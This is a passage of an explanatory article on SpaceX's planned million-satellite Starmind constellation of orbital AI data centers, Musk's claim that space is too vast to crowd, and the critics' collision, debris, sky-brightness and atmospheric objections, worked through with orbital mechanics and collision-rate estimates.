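# Elon Musk's reply to fears that AI data center satellites will crowd Earth's orbit

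## The plan for a million data center satellites

Starmind is SpaceX's planned fleet of up to one million satellites that would run artificial intelligence in Earth orbit. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk leads, already operates Starlink, the largest satellite network in existence. In January 2026, SpaceX applied for approval from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses its satellites. In September critics objected that so many satellites would crowd the space around the planet, and Musk answered that space is immense. The FCC approved part of the application on 25 November 2026 and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

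Each satellite would carry AI chips powered by its own solar panels. Engineers call such a satellite, or a fleet of them, an orbital data center, after the warehouses of computers that do the same work on the ground. A constellation is a fleet that one operator runs as a single system.

### Low Earth orbit

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. Gravity is stronger closer to the Earth, so lower satellites have to move faster. For a circular orbit the speed is $v = \sqrt{GM/r}$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Earth's mass and $r$ is the distance from the Earth's centre. A satellite at an altitude of 550 km moves at 7.6 km per second and circles the Earth in about 96 minutes. At 2,000 km it moves at 6.9 km per second and takes a little over two hours.

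Low Earth orbit extends up to an altitude of about 2,000 km, a limit the FCC also uses in its rules on disposing of old satellites. Traces of the atmosphere slow objects in the lower part of this region, but the drag weakens quickly with height.

A satellite's orbit lies in a flat plane, called its orbital plane. The plane's tilt from the equator is its inclination. A satellite at an inclination of 30 degrees travels between 30 degrees north and 30 degrees south, while one near 90 degrees passes over both poles. Every orbital plane runs through the centre of the Earth, so any two orbits at the same altitude but in different planes cross at two points on opposite sides of the globe. Operators keep satellites apart at those crossings by timing them or by flying them at slightly different altitudes. An orbital shell is a thin band of altitude in which a group of satellites flies, often in many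 planes.

### Orbits that stay in sunlight

Most satellites in low Earth orbit pass through the planet's shadow every time they circle it. At 550 km and an inclination of 30 degrees, a satellite spends between about 26 and 36 minutes of each 96-minute orbit in the dark, depending on the season and the orientation of its orbital plane. During that time, a solar-powered computer would have to slow down, stop or run on batteries.

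A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of this. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly swivels the plane of any tilted orbit. The rate of the swivel is

$$\frac{d\Omega}{dt} = -\frac{3}{2}\,J_2\left(\frac{R}{a}\right)^2 n\cos i$$

where $J_2$ (about 0.00108) measures the bulge, $R$ is the Earth's equatorial radius, $a$ the radius of the orbit, $n$ the satellite's angular speed and $i$ the inclination. Engineers choose $i$ so that the plane swivels through 360 degrees in a year, or just under one degree a day. It then keeps pace with the Earth's journey round the Sun and holds a fixed angle to the sunlight. The answer is always a little more than 90 degrees: 97.7 at an altitude of 575 km and 99.4 at 985 km. Both figures appear in SpaceX's plans.

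Despite its fixed angle to the Sun, a sun-synchronous satellite that crosses the equator at noon and midnight passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit. A dawn-dusk orbit is more useful for solar power because its plane faces the Sun almost directly, so the satellite follows the line between day and night. The news site SpaceWar says sun-synchronous orbits are in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time, which is true of dawn-dusk orbits for most of the year. Because Earth's axis is tilted, a dawn-dusk satellite at 575 km still spends up to about 20 minutes of each orbit in shadow during roughly three months around one solstice. This period is shorter at higher altitudes.

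### What SpaceX applied for

SpaceX filed its application on 30 January 2026. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes up to one million satellites at altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, in sun-synchronous orbits and orbits inclined at 30 degrees, within shells up to 50 km thick. In *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to the application, SpaceX said it chose these orbits to maximise the time the satellites can generate solar power. The 30-degree shells fit that aim less well than the sun-synchronous ones. SpaceWar reported that SpaceX would address this by using some shells for work that needs constant computing and others for peaks in demand.

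The satellites would use lasers to pass data to one another and to Starlink satellites, which would send the results to the ground. Radio would serve only as a backup. Musk responded to news of the filing (Pashankar and Grush, 2026, *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space*) by saying, "I thought we'd start small and work our way up."

SpaceX's plan is for up to one million satellites. FCC rules normally require the operator of such a constellation to launch half of it within six years of getting the licence and all of it within nine. For a million satellites, the nine-year deadline would mean launching an average of about 300 a day. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX asked the FCC to lift this requirement. The rule is meant to stop companies from hoarding rights they don't use, and SpaceX argued that it could not hoard anything because it would use radio only as a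 backup and would claim no protection from interference.

SpaceX's first filing left the layout almost entirely open. In March, SpaceX replied to objectors in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) and offered a "representative" arrangement of four groups of satellites at altitudes between 686 and 1,002 km. The FCC asked whether this was the arrangement SpaceX wanted. In a letter of 29 May, SpaceX (2026) replaced it with six groups, adding two below 600 km, where it intends to begin.

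| Group | Type of orbit | Altitude | Shells | Planes in all shells together | Maximum satellites (nearest thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inclined 26 to 32 degrees | 550 to 568 km | 10 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 2 | Sun-synchronous | 565 to 585 km | 10 | 20 | 100,000 |
| 3 | Inclined 30 degrees | 686 to 718 km | 25 | 750 | 250,000 |
| 4 | Sun-synchronous | 707 to 744 km | 22 | 44 | 245,000 |
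| 5 | Inclined 30 degrees | 946 to 978 km | 25 | 750 | 250,000 |
| 6 | Sun-synchronous | 967 to 1,002 km | 22 | 44 | 254,000 |

The maximums add up to about 1.2 million, but SpaceX gives the total as one million, so it could not fill every group. The sun-synchronous groups account for half of the places and are arranged differently from the rest. A 30-degree shell has 30 planes of 333 satellites each, while a sun-synchronous shell has only two planes, each with between 4,999 and 5,770 satellites. Although the application asked for altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, the whole constellation would now sit in the lower part of that range, in three bands that together span less than 150 km.

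### The AI1 satellite

The application did not give the satellites' size. Musk and Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, gave it in a June 2026 video presenting the first design, AI1. Musk then confirmed on 23 June that the constellation's name was Starmind, as Wall (2026) reported in *Another 'Star' is born*.

AI1 has a computing unit in the middle, with large solar wings and radiators. SpaceX's *Starmind* web page lists a wingspan of 70 m, slightly more than that of a Boeing 747-8, and a height of 20 m when fully unfolded. The chips would draw 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. SpaceX has not tied the design to one chipmaker.

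Each satellite must be large to collect enough power for its chips. In its May letter, SpaceX described a satellite with a total area of 800 square metres, made up of 700 square metres of solar arrays and 100 square metres for the body and radiators. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1.36 kW per square metre, so the arrays would catch roughly 950 kW. To supply 150 kW, they would need to turn about a sixth of that into electricity, which solar cells can do comfortably.

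The letter does not name AI1, and its figures may be for a different version. It gives a mass of 3,000 kg, but the web page advertises 70 kW per ton, which would put the 150 kW AI1 at a little over two tons. Either figure would make the satellite several times as heavy as the average Starlink now in orbit, which weighs just under 600 kg.

SpaceX aims to launch the first satellites in 2027, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026), which draws on remarks by the company's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, at an investor conference on 10 September. SpaceX is building a factory for the satellites in Bastrop, Texas, and hopes to produce and deploy thousands of them "starting as soon as late 2027". The plan relies on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, to carry them into orbit.

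### Why SpaceX wants to compute in orbit

SpaceX's case is about electricity, which AI data centers need in large amounts. The company cites "the growing difficulty of finding electrical power sources" on the ground. The research organisation Forethought agrees in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that this is a real obstacle. New data centers wait several years for a grid connection, and some AI companies have installed their own gas turbines to avoid the wait. A satellite carries its own solar panels, and in the right orbit they get near-constant sunlight that isn't dimmed by air or weather. Forethought estimates that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit yields three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. The satellite also needs less battery storage than a solar-powered data center on the ground, which would need many batteries to run through the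 night. SpaceX adds that a computer in orbit takes up no land. Musk, whose AI company xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two or three years.

Launch cost, cooling and chip supply are also disputed, and SpaceX has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

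### A million against today's numbers

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell counts the objects in orbit that ground stations can track. On 26 November 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) listed 17,316 active satellites, of which 11,177, or about 65 percent, were Starlinks. One million satellites would be about 58 times the number of active satellites and nearly 90 times the number of active Starlinks. That would also be about 28 times the whole catalogue of 35,163 objects, which includes dead satellites, spent rocket stages and debris.

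The increase would be even larger by weight. The active satellites in McDowell's census weigh about 11,600 tonnes in total. A million satellites of 3,000 kg each would weigh three million tonnes, more than 250 times as much.

A million satellites averaging 120 kW each would supply 120 GW of power. That is enough for tens of millions of advanced AI chips, perhaps 100 million, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). For comparison, Forethought cites forecasts that perhaps 100 GW of data centers will be built on the ground by 2030.

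SpaceX's request is also far larger than other companies' proposals. Shortly after the filing, McDowell put the number of satellites in all proposals worldwide at about 1.7 million, including Starmind, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX plans to launch one million satellites*. Other companies have also proposed data center constellations. Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026) reports that the startup Orbital has applied to the FCC for up to 100,000 satellites. Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026) reports that Starcloud has filed for 88,000. Wondrasek's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* (2026) reports that Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin has filed for 51,600 under the name Project Sunrise. These three proposals total just under 240,000 satellites, less than a quarter of SpaceX's figure.

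## The objections of September 2026 and Musk's answer

SpaceX's plan had been before the FCC for seven months when these objections appeared in September 2026. In *If millions of satellites launch to space, is chaos the inevitable outcome?*, O'Callaghan (2026) asked whether orbit could run out of room. Scientific American ran the article in a September issue that it promoted with the line "Orbital Catastrophe Ahead?" On 6 September, The News International reported "intense alarm" among scientists in *Elon Musk, SpaceX eyes 1 million satellites for orbital data centers* (2026). On 22 September, the FCC received *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026) from the Center for Space Environmentalism, which campaigns on congestion and debris in orbit.

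The News International attributed the complaints to astronomers, dark-sky advocates and other critics without naming any of them. Named specialists and organisations had already made most of these complaints in more detail during the spring and summer. The complaints concern collisions, the resulting debris, the night sky and the atmosphere.

### Collisions and debris

SpaceX's critics worry about collisions because close approaches multiply faster than the number of satellites. Early in the year, Scientific American reported that 100 times as many satellites would make 10,000 times as many close approaches, unless operators controlled their positions carefully. Any satellite can come near any other, so the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of satellites. The critics accept that careful control can prevent most close approaches, but they doubt that anyone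 can keep it up for a million satellites, year after year.

Debris is a separate worry because the effects of a single crash can last a long time. Two satellites that collide at orbital speed break into thousands of fragments, each of which can hit something else. Critics cited by The News International warned of Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions make debris faster than the atmosphere removes it. This could make a band of altitudes too dangerous for satellites to work in for decades, but a rocket could still pass through in a few minutes with little risk. The newspaper therefore overstated the danger when it described the result as an "impenetrable field of space debris".

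In March, the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) had raised the risk of a "seed collision", a first crash whose fragments cause others. Even if SpaceX showed that a crash is unlikely in any given year, the Center could still reply that a single crash is enough to set off more.

### The night sky and the atmosphere

Astronomers and dark-sky advocates told The News International that the satellites would far outnumber the stars visible to the naked eye. This is right as a total count, since people can see roughly 9,000 stars without a telescope across both hemispheres, and a million satellites would outnumber them by about a hundred to one. Whether anyone would see more satellites than stars depends on how many satellites are above the horizon, in sunlight and bright enough to notice.

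Most satellites in low Earth orbit fade from view as the night goes on because they pass into the Earth's shadow, but some of Starmind's would not. According to Sky & Telescope's *SpaceX Aims to Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites*, the astronomer John Barentine of Dark Sky Consulting expects satellites in high sun-synchronous orbits to be visible "probably all night long". SpaceX chose those orbits to keep the solar panels in sunlight, which the panels can also reflect to the ground.

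Radio astronomers object as well. SpaceX has decided to send data by laser, which removes much of the usual interference, but a satellite's electronics also give off faint radio noise.

The objection about the atmosphere is that SpaceX's rockets would leave soot and other exhaust at high altitude, and its satellites would leave metal particles as they burn up at the end of their lives. The critics cited by The News International mentioned only the launches. On 8 July, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility had made a broader complaint in a petition to the FCC, published by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation. They asked for an environmental review of orbital data centers.

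They also asked the FCC to pause licences for such constellations, according to Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*. The coalition says the FCC has historically licensed satellites without any environmental review, even though the number of active satellites rose from about 1,400 in 2015 to 15,000 in 2026. Jan Hasselman, a senior attorney at Earthjustice, argued that the law requires the FCC to consider all the effects of these proposals. "If we have to sue so that they comply, we will," he said.

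### SpaceX's case to the FCC

In its January application, SpaceX had said it would keep its satellites within narrow shells, "leaving sufficient room to deconflict against other systems with comparable ambitions". To deconflict is to arrange orbits so that satellites do not meet. Behind the Black's *SpaceX submits proposal to FCC for new constellation of one million satellites* quotes the passage. SpaceX also described the altitudes it wanted as "largely unused", Scientific American reported.

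This argument is narrower than Musk's. SpaceX was telling the FCC that other companies could fit their constellations above and below its own. It left open how close together its satellites would fly inside each shell, where most of a million satellites' encounters with one another would happen. And the fact that an altitude is largely unused today is weak evidence of what conditions will be like after SpaceX has put hundreds of thousands of satellites there.

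The FCC invited comments, and not all of them were hostile. The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on the sustainable use of space, credited SpaceX's safety record in its *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), filed on 6 March. On 16 March SpaceX answered its opponents on astronomy, brightness and orbital safety together, and dismissed environmental and sustainability concerns as "baseless fearmongering". The Center for Space Environmentalism quoted that phrase in its reply of 23 March, argued that SpaceX had dismissed the concerns without addressing them, and pointed to the crowding of the shells and the seed collision. The American Astronomical Society (2026), the main organisation of professional astronomers in the United States, filed a reply to SpaceX on the same day.

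The dispute resumed in September over an ex parte communication from SpaceX. In FCC proceedings, this is a message or meeting outside the formal rounds of comment, and the company must normally disclose it so that others can respond. The Center for Space Environmentalism responded on 22 September. By then SpaceX had added the two groups below 600 km to the disputed plan.

The Center has filed comments on the data center constellations of SpaceX, Blue Origin, Starcloud and other companies, so an assurance about how well SpaceX flies its own satellites would address only part of its concern.

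### Musk's answer from 2021 to 2026

Musk made this argument before anyone had proposed a million satellites. In December 2021, when Starlink had fewer than 2,000 satellites in orbit, Josef Aschbacher, the head of the European Space Agency, complained that Musk was in effect making the rules for space himself. Musk replied in a Financial Times interview that space is "extremely enormous", that satellites are "very tiny", and that tens of billions of them could fit close to the Earth.

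Musk supported the figure with a comparison to cars. He said that a couple of thousand cars spread over the whole Earth would be nothing, and that orbit has more room. Each orbital shell has a larger area than the Earth's surface, and he suggested that another shell could fit every ten metres or so above it. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell objected in the same newspaper that satellites need far larger gaps than cars, because at orbital speed they need far more distance to change course in time. Starmind's AI1 satellite, which is 20 m tall and 70 m across, would also not fit within a ten-metre shell, even if SpaceX could hold its altitude perfectly.

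After SpaceX filed the Starmind application in January 2026, Musk returned to the argument on X. He wrote that the satellites would be so far apart that it would be hard to see one from another, and that space is too vast to comprehend.

Musk gave his best-known version of this answer in the June video that introduced AI1. The Singju Post (2026), which published a transcript, dates the video to 9 June. Dan Huot, who presented it for SpaceX, raised the subject by saying that a fleet of a million satellites would still have "plenty of room to move around". Musk agreed, saying, "Space is really big, so it's not like space is going to get crowded." He added that space is "enormous" and that, compared with the Earth, the satellites are "so tiny you can't even see them".

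At the end of August, Musk mocked a different set of critics, who say that nobody can cool a data center in orbit, according to Benzinga's *SPCX CEO Elon Musk Mocks AI-in-Space Critics* (2026). In September, he answered the objections about crowding as he had since 2021, by saying that space is immense and the satellites will not fill it.

The June remarks circulated again after the FCC's decision in November. On 28 November, Gary Bolyer shared a clip on Substack and wrote that Musk "was asked if a million satellites would crowd the sky". Bolyer's quotation of Musk matches the June transcript almost exactly, with the sentences in a slightly different order, so the clip almost certainly comes from that video. If so, Musk was agreeing with a colleague in a SpaceX production, not answering a sceptical question, and no critic was present to ask what he meant by "crowded".

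### The claims inside the answer

Musk's remarks are short, but together with what Huot and the engineer Ian Dahl said beside him, they contain four claims that people can check:

1. There is ample room for a million satellites.
2. The satellites can move out of each other's way.
3. SpaceX has the experience to run a constellation of this size.
4. The satellites are too small to see.

Musk's claim about room in space is true of space as a whole, but these satellites have to stay near Earth, so the claim needs checking against the altitudes SpaceX would use. In the video, Musk put these at "maybe" 600 to 800 km. The layout SpaceX had given the FCC eleven days earlier extends both below and above that range, and only about two-fifths of its satellite positions fall within it.

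The answer also depends on the number of satellites. It covers the figure Huot gave, up to a million, but not the much larger plan Musk described later in the same video. Musk hoped to be launching 100 GW of computing power a year in about three and a half years, and eventually a terawatt (1,000 GW) a year. With satellites like AI1, at 150 kW each, 100 GW would take about 670,000 satellites a year and a terawatt about 6.7 million. Larger satellites would reduce these numbers, and Musk told viewers to take the dates "with a grain of salt".

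Huot's "room to move around" depends on steering, because empty space helps a satellite avoid a collision only if the satellite can move into it. Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC Filings Outline Orbital AI Data Centers Built on Optical Mesh* reports a more exact formal commitment from SpaceX, under which each satellite would carry redundant propulsion and SpaceX would act on any predicted close pass with a collision risk above 1 in 100,000. That threshold is stricter than common industry practice. Assessing the commitment requires knowing how many manoeuvres a million satellites would have to make, and what happens when a satellite fails and can no longer manoeuvre.

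Huot suggested that SpaceX now had "a pretty good idea" of how to run very large constellations safely, and Dahl replied that it was "the only operator that has any experience of that scale". Howell (2026) quoted the exchange two days later in *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space*. Huot put Starlink at about 10,000 satellites. No other operator has a fleet close to that size, and the Secure World Foundation's comments show that specialists outside SpaceX respect its record. SpaceX also has to report to the FCC on Starlink every six months, so its regulator can check how the fleet is doing. But Starmind would be about a hundred times larger, so this experience counts in SpaceX's favour only if the methods that work for 10,000 satellites still work for a million.

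Dahl added that SpaceX knows "how tightly we can pack the satellites and fly them safely". This is in tension with Musk's remark a moment earlier, because an engineer who has to work out how tightly to pack satellites is treating room as limited, at least in the orbits that SpaceX wants.

Musk's claim about size is right in one sense. He was asking viewers to imagine zooming out from a satellite until they could see the whole Earth, which is about 180,000 times as wide as AI1. On a globe one metre across, the satellite would be less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, much thinner than a human hair.

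Musk's comparison doesn't show how visible the satellites would be in the night sky, though many people will hear his remark as a promise about that. From the ground, a 70 m satellite passing 700 km overhead would appear about a third as wide as the smallest detail most people can make out, so it would look like a point of light, as stars do. Whether people could see it would depend on how much sunlight it reflected towards the ground, however small it looked. Musk was comparing the satellites with a planet, while McDowell was comparing them with other satellites when he called them "ginormous" in Sky & Telescope. McDowell estimated their width at about 100 m before SpaceX had published AI1's dimensions.

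### Objections the answer leaves out

Musk's answer does not address the atmosphere. The harm that critics fear there grows with the number of launches and the weight of the satellites that burn up, regardless of how much room there is in orbit. In the June video, Musk said that about 2,500 tons a year now go into orbit and that Starship could raise this to a million tons a year, 400 times as much, in about three years. He also said the rocket would eventually fly more than once an hour.

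Musk also says little in his answer about what follows a collision. Fragments cannot be steered, and they spread from the altitude of the crash into orbits that other satellites use. The experience and propulsion that SpaceX offers as safeguards therefore matter mainly before the first accident. Nor does he address telescopes, which record objects far too faint for the eye. Even if most people never noticed Starmind, its satellites could still appear in astronomers' images.

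Aschbacher's 2021 complaint was about who decides how companies and countries share orbit. Musk replied that there is space for everyone, but that would settle the matter only if orbit had room for tens of billions of satellites. If the useful altitudes can safely hold far fewer, a company that fills them first leaves less for others, and the FCC has to decide how much one applicant may take.

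## How much room a million satellites would have

A million satellites would easily fit near the Earth if all they had to do was stay still. Nearly all of SpaceX's planned shells lie between 500 and 1,000 km, and the volume between those altitudes is

$$V = \frac{4}{3}\pi\left[(R+1000)^3 - (R+500)^3\right]$$

where $R$ is the Earth's mean radius, 6,371 km. This comes to about $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ cubic km. Each of a million satellites would have about 320,000 cubic km, the volume of a cube 68 km on a side, so they would sit about 68 km apart on average. That is nearly 1,000 times the wingspan of AI1. Cars in the same proportion would be more than 4 km apart. As a description of a single moment, Musk's comparison with cars is fair.

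SpaceX made a similar argument to the FCC in March, when Amazon objected to the amount of space the constellation would take up. SpaceX replied that "even basic math" would show the satellites using only 0.005 percent of the 1.1 trillion cubic km between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. It drew a tube 1 km wide around each orbital plane and added up the volumes. The sum is correct, since the March layout had 1,544 planes and each tube holds about 35,500 cubic km, for a total of 55 million cubic km. The May layout has 1,908 planes and would use about 0.006 percent.

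The satellites could still collide despite using a small share of the volume, because the tubes cross and satellites move through them at more than 7 km per second.

### Chance collisions

A parked car stays where it is, but a satellite in these orbits covers 68 km in about nine seconds. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, point out that satellites fill very little of a shell at any moment, but each one circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and so has many chances to meet the others. They estimate the danger with a formula that physicists use for collisions between gas molecules. For one satellite among many, it is

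$$\text{collisions per second} = n\,\sigma\,v$$

where $n$ is the number of satellites per cubic km, $\sigma$ is the collision cross-section and $v$ is the typical speed of one satellite relative to another. The collision cross-section is the target area that two objects present to each other.

The relative speed of two satellites depends on the angle at which their orbits cross. If both move at orbital speed $v_o$ and their directions differ by an angle $\theta$, their relative speed is $2v_o\sin(\theta/2)$, which is almost zero if they travel side by side and twice the orbital speed if they meet head-on. Thiele and colleagues averaged this over randomly oriented orbits and got four-thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 km per second.

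A reasonable collision cross-section for two satellites of AI1's size is 1,000 square metres, which counts a collision whenever their centres pass within about 18 m of each other. Long satellites can hit each other even when their centres are well apart. Thiele and colleagues note that two thin rods of length $L$, pointing in random directions, typically collide when their centres come within about $0.3L$. For a 70 m wingspan, that distance is 21 m, which would give a cross-section of almost 1,400 square metres.

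A satellite with a collision cross-section of 1,000 square metres, moving at 10 km per second relative to the others, sweeps out about 316,000 cubic km a year. That is close to the 320,000 cubic km each satellite has to itself, so each would be in about one collision a year on average. Because every collision involves two satellites, a million of them would have about half a million collisions a year, the first within a minute or so.

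The calculation assumes that the satellites fly on random orbits, spread evenly between 500 and 1,000 km, and that nobody steers them. It gives the rate at the start, before any crash has removed satellites or added debris. SpaceX plans to place its satellites in orderly orbits and [move them out of the way](#) when a close pass looks dangerous, so the calculation is not a forecast for Starmind.

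For there to be fewer than one collision a year, orderly orbits and steering would together have to prevent all but one in every half a million collisions that would otherwise happen.

The estimated number of collisions also scales with the cross-section. SpaceX leaves the solar arrays out of its own collision analysis because its tests suggest that a hit on their thin, flexible material makes little debris. If only strikes between the satellites' bodies and radiators count, at 100 square metres per satellite, the cross-section falls to about 400 square metres and the total to about 200,000 collisions a year.

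### Why collisions grow with the square of the number

Like close approaches, chance collisions depend on the number of pairs. $N$ satellites make $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, which is close to $N^2/2$ when $N$ is large. The total number of chance collisions in a volume $V$ is therefore

$$\text{collisions per second} = \frac{N^2\,\sigma\,v}{2V}$$

For satellites of AI1's size orbiting between 500 and 1,000 km, the formula gives about 50 chance collisions a year with 10,000 satellites, 5,000 with 100,000 and 500,000 with a million. Each satellite's risk grows only in proportion to the number of others, from about 1 percent a year to 10 percent and then to an average of one hit a year. SpaceX's record with Starlink comes from the low end of this range.

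The square law also applies to satellites from different companies. The Secure World Foundation lists 88,000 planned satellites from Starcloud at 600 to 850 km and 20,000 from Cowboy Space at 700 to 1,000 km. If these satellites were as large as Starmind's and shared the same space, there would be 11 percent more satellites and 23 percent more chance collisions.

### The same sum for the authorised shells

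Starmind would occupy only parts of the range between 500 and 1,000 km. The FCC's November decision allows six sets of altitudes and inclinations (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). In SpaceX's May layout, the six groups form three bands of altitude, each with a 30-degree group and a sun-synchronous group whose altitudes partly overlap. Together the bands hold about $9.6 \times 10^{10}$ cubic km, less than a third of the volume in the first calculation.

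The table shows the same calculation for these bands. The groups' maximum sizes add up to more than a million satellites, so each group is reduced by the same proportion to bring the total to one million.

| Altitude band | Satellites | Space per satellite | Chance hits per satellite per year | Chance collisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 to 585 km | 167,000 | 127,000 cubic km | 2.5 | 210,000 |
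| 686 to 744 km | 413,000 | 89,000 cubic km | 3.6 | 730,000 |
| 946 to 1,002 km | 420,000 | 90,000 cubic km | 3.5 | 730,000 |

The total is about 1.7 million collisions a year, more than three times the figure for the wider volume. The average spacing falls only from 68 km to about 46 km, so it is a poor guide to the risk.

According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the four groups above 600 km still need a debris plan. If SpaceX used only the other two groups and filled them to their maximum, about 200,000 satellites would share a band 35 km thick. If those satellites were on random orbits and did not steer, each would be hit about three times a year.

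In June 2025, Starlink's busiest region, around 550 km up, averaged about two satellites per ten million cubic km, according to Thiele and colleagues. They calculated that without any control, two objects there would pass within 10 m of each other about once every 11 days. Starmind's lower band, if full, would be about 47 times as dense, with much larger satellites.

### How ordered orbits reduce the risk

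A well-run constellation is more orderly than a set of random orbits. Satellites in the same plane and at the same altitude follow one another around the Earth at the same speed, so they can fly close together without colliding. In SpaceX's sun-synchronous planes, the satellites would be only 8 or 9 km apart, each passing a given point just over a second after the one in front. This is far closer than the 68 km average, but it is safer than random orbits as long as every satellite keeps its place.

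The orbital planes within each 30-degree shell cross one another. With 30 planes in a shell, a satellite crosses the other 29 at 58 points on every orbit, or about once every 100 seconds. The satellites in each plane are about 130 km apart, so others can pass between them. The best timing for any two planes keeps their satellites more than 50 km apart, but the gaps are smaller when all 30 planes have to fit together.

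The orbital planes of different shells also have to keep their arrangement relative to one another, but the Earth's bulge swivels them at different rates. If two shells inclined at 30 degrees are 32 km apart in altitude, at around 700 km, the planes of the higher one fall behind by about a tenth of a degree a day, or 35 degrees a year. SpaceX says it can stop this drift by giving the shells slightly different inclinations, so that their planes swivel at the same rate. It calls this "RAAN-locking", after the right ascension of the ascending node, the angle that describes which way an orbital plane faces.

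SpaceX also plans to use frozen orbits. The Earth's uneven gravity makes satellites rise and fall by several kilometres on each orbit, and in a frozen orbit they do so at the same places every time. Neighbouring shells can then rise and fall together, which matters because they would be only 1.3 to 2.2 km apart if SpaceX spaced them evenly within each group.

The benefit lasts only while the operator maintains the pattern. Drag and small errors move satellites out of place, and a satellite that loses power or propulsion cannot return. To test how much today's arrangement helps, Thiele and colleagues simulated the objects tracked in June 2025 on their actual orbits, without avoidance manoeuvres. Somewhere in orbit, two objects passed within 1 km of each other every 44 seconds, compared with every 36 seconds in the formula for random orbits, so the existing order made little difference to the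 total. The simulation included many operators' satellites and a great deal of debris, so it doesn't rule out a better result for a single fleet that SpaceX designs from the start. It does show that arranging each constellation well is not enough to keep orbit as a whole orderly.

### Where near-polar orbits cross

A satellite on a tilted orbit spends more time near its highest latitude, where it moves almost due east or west before turning back, than near the equator. Satellites therefore bunch up at the northern and southern edges of the region they cover. SpaceX's lowest sun-synchronous group has an inclination of 97.7 degrees. Averaged over all longitudes, satellites at that inclination are about nine times as dense at a latitude of 80 degrees as at the equator. The satellites at a 30-degree inclination also bunch up near 30 degrees north and south.

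The crossing points follow a similar pattern. Two circular orbits with the same inclination $i$, whose planes face directions that differ by an angle $\Delta\Omega$, cross at a latitude $\varphi$ given by

$$\tan\varphi = |\tan i|\,\cos\left(\frac{\Delta\Omega}{2}\right)$$

Orbital planes inclined at 97.7 degrees cross at a latitude of 82 degrees when they are 30 degrees apart, at 79 degrees when they are 90 degrees apart, and at 62 degrees even when they are 150 degrees apart. Nearly all the crossings between near-polar orbits are therefore in two small regions around the poles, and an average over the whole shell understates the danger there.

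SpaceX would avoid many polar crossings within its own fleet by putting only two orbital planes in each sun-synchronous shell. Most of the remaining crossings would be with other operators' satellites, such as those in sun-synchronous orbits that photograph the Earth at other times of day.

The two planes in a shell could still cross each other. Smith notes that satellites of this kind can fly north over the equator at either dawn or dusk and get the same sunlight either way. If SpaceX used one plane of each type, the angle between them would be 180 degrees and they would cross at the equator instead of near the poles. The satellites would meet almost head-on, at about 15 km per second. With nearly 5,000 satellites in each plane, even the best timing would leave only about 600 m between passing satellites, unless SpaceX put the planes at different altitudes.

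### How many slots orbit could hold

Researchers mean two different things by the capacity of orbit. In *The Capacity of Low Earth Orbit Computed using Source-sink Modeling*, D'Ambrosio, Lifson and Linares (2022) distinguish "intrinsic" capacity from risk-based capacity. Intrinsic capacity is the number of working satellites that can follow assigned paths indefinitely without coming too close to one another. Risk-based capacity also accounts for debris, dead satellites and the collisions they cause.

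A slot is a moving region of space reserved for one satellite. To count slots, engineers choose a minimum distance between satellites, then work out how many satellites fit in one shell and how many shells they can stack. *A Method for Generating Closely Packed Orbital Shells* (2022) concludes that many satellites can fit in each shell at reasonable distances, and that stacking the shells more closely will probably matter more as demand grows. It recommends matching the shapes of neighbouring orbits to the Earth's gravity, much as SpaceX proposes to do with frozen orbits.

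An operator could also fit more satellites into an orbit by controlling their positions more precisely. *On the Theory of Uniform Satellite Constellation Reconfiguration* (2021) describes how to divide an existing slot into several smaller ones along the same orbit. The smaller slots stay inside the original, so they keep the required distance from other operators' slots. Halving the length of each slot would double the number of satellites in a plane.

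If satellites filled every altitude from 500 to 1,000 km as densely as SpaceX would fill its three bands, about four million would fit. If the shells were ten metres apart, as Musk suggested in 2021, the same altitudes would hold about 500 million, far short of his figure of tens of billions.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues published the best-known estimate, that 12.6 million satellites could operate between 200 and 900 km. Instead of counting slots, they divided this region into 20 shells and used equations to track the numbers of working satellites, dead satellites and pieces of debris in each. The equations treat collisions as chance events, as the gas formula does, but assume that working satellites avoid 99 percent of collisions with one another. The researchers then looked for the largest population that could remain stable while losing no more than 7 percent of its satellites to collisions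 and debris.

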